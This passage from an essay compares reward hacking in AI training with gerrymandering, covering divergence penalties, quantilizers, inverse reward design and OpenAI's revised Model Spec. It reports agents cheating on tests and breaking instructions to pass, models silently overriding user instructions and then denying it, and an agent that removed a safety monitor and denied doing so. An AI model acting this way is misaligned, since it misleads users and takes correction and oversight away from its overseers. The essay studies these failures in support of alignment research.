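Gain in true reward ≥ (1 ÷ r) × (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

with each gain in standard deviations. The distance χ² is the average, over the new policy's behavior, of how many times as likely each action has become, minus one. With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a χ² of 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5. With a χ² of 4, the bound is −0.25, so the theorem no longer rules out harm. It doesn't promise that a developer can find a policy with a positive bound, and estimating *r* takes some access to the true reward.

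The theorem uses χ² because it penalizes rare behavior much more heavily than KL. Suppose the new model gives a particular answer 10% of the time. If the reference model gave it once in 1,000 tries, KL is 0.37 and χ² is 9.8. If it was once in a million tries, KL is still only 1.06, but χ² is about 10,000.

What the penalty compares also matters when a task takes many steps. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy counted the cost of insulin, so a program could save money by giving slightly less at each step. Every dose was close to the reference policy's, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. A penalty that compares how often the two policies reach each situation can catch drift that a penalty comparing single actions can miss. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one answer, but not for an agent that works through a long task.

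These are some of the true rewards from the experiments, where higher is better:

| Task | Reference policy | Proxy alone | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
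| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tried |

Either penalty prevented the disasters in the "proxy alone" column. But the table shows results for each method's best λ, which the researchers could find only because they could see the true reward. For the chatbot, they used a larger reward model in place of the true reward, and they did not train on it because enough optimization could exploit it too.

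### Choosing at random from the top

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed limiting the search itself with a *quantilizer*, an AI system that ranks the actions in some base distribution, such as what people would probably do, and picks one at random from the top few percent. A party that generates 1,000 neutral maps and proposes its favorite is a maximizer, whereas a quantilizer set to 10% would pick at random from the party's 100 favorites.

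Under that setting, no action can become more than ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If one map in 10,000 has a terrible unmeasured feature, the chance of choosing such a map is at most one in 1,000, while a maximizer might choose one every time. The expected harm is also at most ten times that of the base distribution, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, or 100 times if the quantilizer picks from the top 1%. Picking the best of *n* answers has a similar limit, since no answer becomes more than *n* times as likely. In the reward-model experiment that picked from 12,500 answers, this limit gave almost no protection.

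Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the guarantee in terms of human demonstrations. Suppose the proxy omits only costs, and the demonstrations lose an average of *k* points to those omitted costs. A quantilizer that picks from the top fraction *q* then has

Average true reward ≥ average proxy score − *k* ÷ *q*

Being more selective raises the proxy score but also raises the largest possible hidden loss. If the demonstrations' proxy scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, the guarantees are as follows:

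| Selection | Average proxy score | Guarantee if *k* is 0.2 | Guarantee if *k* is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All demonstrations | 5 | 4.8 | 4 |
| Top 50% | 7.5 | 7.1 | 5.5 |
| Top 20% | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| Top 10% | 9.5 | 7.5 | −0.5 |
| Top 1% | 9.95 | −10.1 | −90.1 |

The quantilizer's guarantee fails if the omitted part of the reward can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad. A few huge unmeasured benefits could then offset equally large harms in the demonstrators' average, and the quantilizer might select only the harmful actions. In that case, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

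In three simulated games, Carey compared quantilizers with plain imitation and with a program that maximized the proxy. The maximizer gamed the proxy in all three and did worse than the quantilizers. But only one quantilizer clearly beat imitation, in a game where a one-legged robot had to hop forward and the proxy rewarded it for leaning forward. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including video pinball, the only game with a theoretical guarantee.

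### What a poor reference costs

The last column of the quantilizer table assumes more careless demonstrators. The best guarantee falls from 8 to 5.5 and comes from selecting from the top half rather than the top fifth. A developer who doesn't know how careless the demonstrators were may select too narrowly and lose the protection entirely.

A weak reference also limits how much a model can improve. In the traffic and glucose simulations, training with the χ² penalty on situations and actions produced about 85% as much improvement as training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulation it produced 11% as much, perhaps because the good policies there were far from the reference. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes the same trade-off for a system that imitates a good person. It is very unlikely to take over the world but also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry,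 since people rarely do either.

A third drawback is that *Correlated Proxies* defines reward hacking as doing worse than the reference policy, so if the reference is bad enough, a model can exploit a flaw in the proxy and still count as an improvement. Utah's redistricting dispute had a similar problem, because the legislature's map looked much less unusual when compared with neutral maps that ignored the boundary of Salt Lake County.

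Distance from a baseline does not distinguish good departures from bad ones. A Massachusetts map with one Republican seat is an outlier, but it is closer to proportional representation than the typical map. Similarly, an answer that is unusual for the reference model may be much better than its usual answers. A court asks for the reasons behind an outlier map, whereas a KL penalty lowers the reward by the same amount whatever the reason for the departure.

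### Gaps in contracts and rewards

The judges in Georgia's population case asked for reasons even though the maps were within the 10% limit. Similarly, a developer can have a person or another model review behavior that has already passed the metrics.

Legal scholars and economists have a theory of why such review is necessary. A *complete contract* would state what each side must do in every situation, and almost nobody can write one. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue that reward functions are incomplete for much the same reasons. Designers can't anticipate every situation, adding detail takes time and money, and some things that matter are impossible to verify. Designers also sometimes leave gaps on purpose, expecting to fill them when they know more.

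Their main example is a robot that earns points for carrying boxes across a room. It trained in an empty room, but now a vase is in its path. The reward doesn't mention vases, so the robot knocks the vase over. A human mover whose contract pays only for boxes would walk around the vase, because courts, employers and ordinary manners add unwritten terms to her contract.

A rule against disturbing anything would not be an adequate substitute. The boxes might contain medical equipment for badly injured people, in which case nobody would care about the vase. Or the vase might be sacred to those same people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that an AI system needs to predict what the people around it would condemn and count that against an action. Today's language models have been trained on enough text to predict that a broken vase would be unwelcome. Giving that prediction enough weight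 is harder. In the experiments with impossible tests, agents often broke an explicit instruction to pass.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse reward design* is a way to fill some of these gaps mathematically. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the situations she had in mind. The system estimates

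P(true reward given written reward) ∝ P(written reward given true reward) × P(true reward)

and acts cautiously where the plausible true rewards conflict. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) spells out the central assumption, which is that designers tend to choose written rewards that produce good behavior in the training environment.

Suppose the robot initially assigns a 50% probability to its designer caring about vases. She trained it in rooms without vases, so she had no reason to mention them, and the probability stays at 50%. If breaking a vase loses 5 points when she cares and none when she doesn't, and a detour always loses 1, the expected loss from going straight is 2.5, and the robot should take the detour. But if the training rooms had been full of vases, a designer who cared would probably have mentioned them. If such a designer would omit vases 10% of the time and an indifferent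 one 90% of the time, the probability that she cares falls to 10%. The expected loss from going straight is then 0.5, and a robot that only compares expected losses would go straight.

Ohio's Supreme Court reasoned similarly about toss-up districts, interpreting the required ratio in light of its purpose. This method works only if the rule is reliable evidence of its purpose. Utah's legislature wrote a test for its own maps, and a reader who assumed that the test faithfully carried out Proposition 4 would have inferred the wrong purpose.

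Inverse reward design assumes that designers act in good faith, which is a safer assumption in AI than in redistricting because developers usually want their rewards to work. It also assumes that the reward works in training, which is less safe. The CoastRunners boat, for example, circled its lagoon in the same game it trained on. The method is therefore better suited to a reward that its designers have already watched in use than to a first draft.

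### OpenAI's revised Model Spec

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published by OpenAI, explains that models should use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The new version rests on five values: faithfulness to what people intend, limiting harm, being honest and open, supporting people's ability to choose for themselves, and taking care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new version drops most of the detailed rules about style. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that firm limits remain, but users and developers can change most of the other rules.

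The Spec warns against two opposite mistakes. A model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in cases nobody anticipated, while one that "privately decides" what someone really wants takes a decision away from that person. If a user asks for help with an angry e-mail, the model can point out that he may regret it, but it should not treat that guess as a decision he has already made. The Spec also forbids getting around a restriction through delegation or indirect action, as Florida's consultants did when they submitted their maps under other people's names.

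Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, approves of much of this but objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so a model can't learn from them what to do when the values conflict. Developers also have to turn values into something they can test. In one of OpenAI's evaluations, a grader model checks answers against the Spec using a short rubric for each prompt. The Spec alone should in theory be enough, but OpenAI found that the rubrics made the grader more accurate. If a developer used such a grader's judgments as a reward, it would have the same weaknesses as any other rubric.

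Relying on a model's judgment has its own risks. AlShikh (2026), in *I Know Better Than You*, gave 15 models 145 clear and lawful business tasks, such as drafting payment terms that two companies had already negotiated, and counted how often they changed the instructions without telling the user. Claude Opus 5.5 did so on 42.8% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 on 29.7%. The other 13 models averaged 5.8%. Some of the changes may have been improvements, but users can't reject changes they don't know about.

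Claude Opus 5.5 was also the model that never cheated in Vaid's experiments and always reported the faulty test. Resistance to gaming a metric and willingness to override an instruction may both come from a tendency to act on what the task seems to be for. Two studies of one model can't establish this, but they are a reason to test for both together.

The comparison with a court is also incomplete, because under the Model Spec the model is supposed to interpret its own instructions. That would be like trusting the legislature to respect the spirit of redistricting law. Florida's constitution required this of its legislature, and the ban worked only after outsiders obtained documents and judges wrote down their reasons. A closer AI equivalent to a court would be a separate reviewer who sees everything the agent did, has to explain each verdict, and does not supply the reward.

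### Gaming without a rival

Every gerrymander benefits someone. North Carolina's Republican leaders wanted ten seats before anyone drew the map, and no change to the rules would have made them want fewer. A training process has no such preference. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that economists assume a worker has her own interests, while an AI system and its designer share a goal in principle, because the designer sets it.

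Failures are easier to correct in reward design than in redistricting, because a developer can rewrite the reward and train again. Some simple remedies are also possible. For example, GPT-5 cheated much less on large projects when it could flag a faulty task and stop. A legislature would be unlikely to give up a safe majority just because it could report a flaw in the compactness rule.

But the same difference makes failures harder to find. Judges know that a partisan mapmaker wants seats, so they count seats. Training on a flawed reward can change almost anything, including how often a model writes lists and whether it leaves out numbers. A purpose test like Florida's also helps little, because there may be no purpose to uncover. A developer can question the model, but its answers are not fully reliable. When AlShikh challenged 65 of the Claude overrides, the model admitted substituting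 its own judgment in about three-quarters of them. In a fifth, it deflected, denied the change or kept its caveats.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield add that the shared goal exists only in principle. Once the written reward differs from what the designer wants, the system's actions can work against her as a rival's would. In 2018, they considered it speculative that a system might also hide information to protect its original goal. According to Constantin, OpenAI said in October 2026 that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. One incident doesn't show that the agent has a lasting goal, but a reviewer faces much the same problem with an agent that conceals its actions as with the Florida consultants.

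### Agreement about the purpose

Supporters of partisan symmetry and supporters of proportionality can agree on every number about a Utah map and still disagree about whether it is fair. The AI case is easier for tasks with an undisputed purpose. Everyone agrees that a compiler should work on new programs, so a developer can write hidden tests for it without first settling a political argument.

People can agree on a purpose without having a complete measure of it. In *SpecBench*, everyone agreed on what the database should do, but an agent still produced one that failed most of the hidden tests.

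Setting objectives for a general-purpose assistant is at least as hard as redistricting. Mowshowitz notes that the Model Spec's five values often conflict, and users disagree about how to rank them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue more broadly, from economics, that no coherent measure of social welfare can rest only on people's separate judgments of their own well-being. Somebody has to decide whose values count and how much. A state makes that choice in public for one map, while an AI company makes it for users in many countries.

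### One map and millions of answers

A state usually adopts one congressional map a decade, and challengers can spend months examining it. A reward function may score millions of answers in a single training run, too many for people to review each one that closely. If a grader gives undeserved credit to one answer in 1,000, it makes about 1,000 such mistakes per million answers, and training makes answers like those more common.

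Repetition also weakens the guarantees. A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% makes any one action at most ten times as likely as it is under the base distribution. Over ten choices, a particular sequence can become up to ten billion times as likely. This helps explain why quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, a problem that MIRI acknowledges.

Scale therefore makes supervision harder. Random audits help, but they need to be large. If one answer in 1,000 is seriously bad, a reviewer who reads 300 random answers has about a 26% chance of seeing one, and would need to read about 3,000 for a 95% chance.

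Learning from mistakes is easier in AI than in redistricting. Florida held two congressional elections under a map that its courts later rejected, and Ohio elected its legislature in 2022 under a plan that its Supreme Court had already rejected twice. An AI developer can stop a training run, compare several rewards on the same model and discard a bad result before anyone uses it. Leaving a gap in a reward and filling it later is reasonable in a test environment, but much riskier when an agent is already sending payments or running laboratory equipment.

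### Sampling good behavior

An analyst can generate thousands of lawful maps because a program can check population, contiguity and county splits. We have no similar ensemble of good behavior to compare a model with, because no program can check whether behavior is good. Sampling from the reference model shows what is typical of that model, including its mistakes. This makes the AI case harder, and I don't see how the penalties or quantilizers, which take a base distribution as given, would fix it.

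Even so, part of the ensemble method carries over to reward design. Neutral maps are drawn without voting data, so a real map whose partisan result is unusual among them needs an explanation beyond the neutral criteria. The reference model is useful for a similar reason, because the new reward had no influence on it. A developer can measure many features of both models' answers and investigate whatever changed most. Eisenstein and colleagues made a similar comparison to reach their finding about lists, though they used the human training data as the baseline. Such comparisons can reveal a change that nobody asked for, but a person still has to decide whether it is an improvement.

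### Whether the comparison misleads

A skeptic could argue that gerrymandering is mainly a conflict of interest, while flawed rewards are mainly an engineering problem. The rules on population and compactness fail because the law lets a party that benefits from the map draw it, and states do better when someone else does. Nobody benefits when a model writes too many lists, and better data or a stronger grader will reduce the errors. On this view, a developer who thinks like a redistricting lawyer will put too much effort into secrecy and suspicion. Hiding the tests from coding agents brought cheating close to zero, but it also made the agents worse at honest work.

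The skeptic is right about much of this. Cut-and-freeze protocols, bans on partisan intent and searches for incriminating e-mails all depend on people with known interests, so they have no direct use in ordinary training. *SpecBench* also supports the skeptic's view of what usually goes wrong, since most failures there came from features that didn't work together and deliberate tricks were rare.

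The metrics are weak regardless of anyone's motives. A compactness score doesn't measure votes, no matter who draws the map, and Duchin's party-blind program produced lopsided results in several states. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot likewise reduces the attribute that its proxy omits, even though its objective doesn't penalize that attribute. Better measurement solves only part of the problem. In the medical experiment, the stronger grader wrongly gave credit far less often, but judges without the rubric still preferred the untrained model, probably because the rubrics gave little weight to accuracy.
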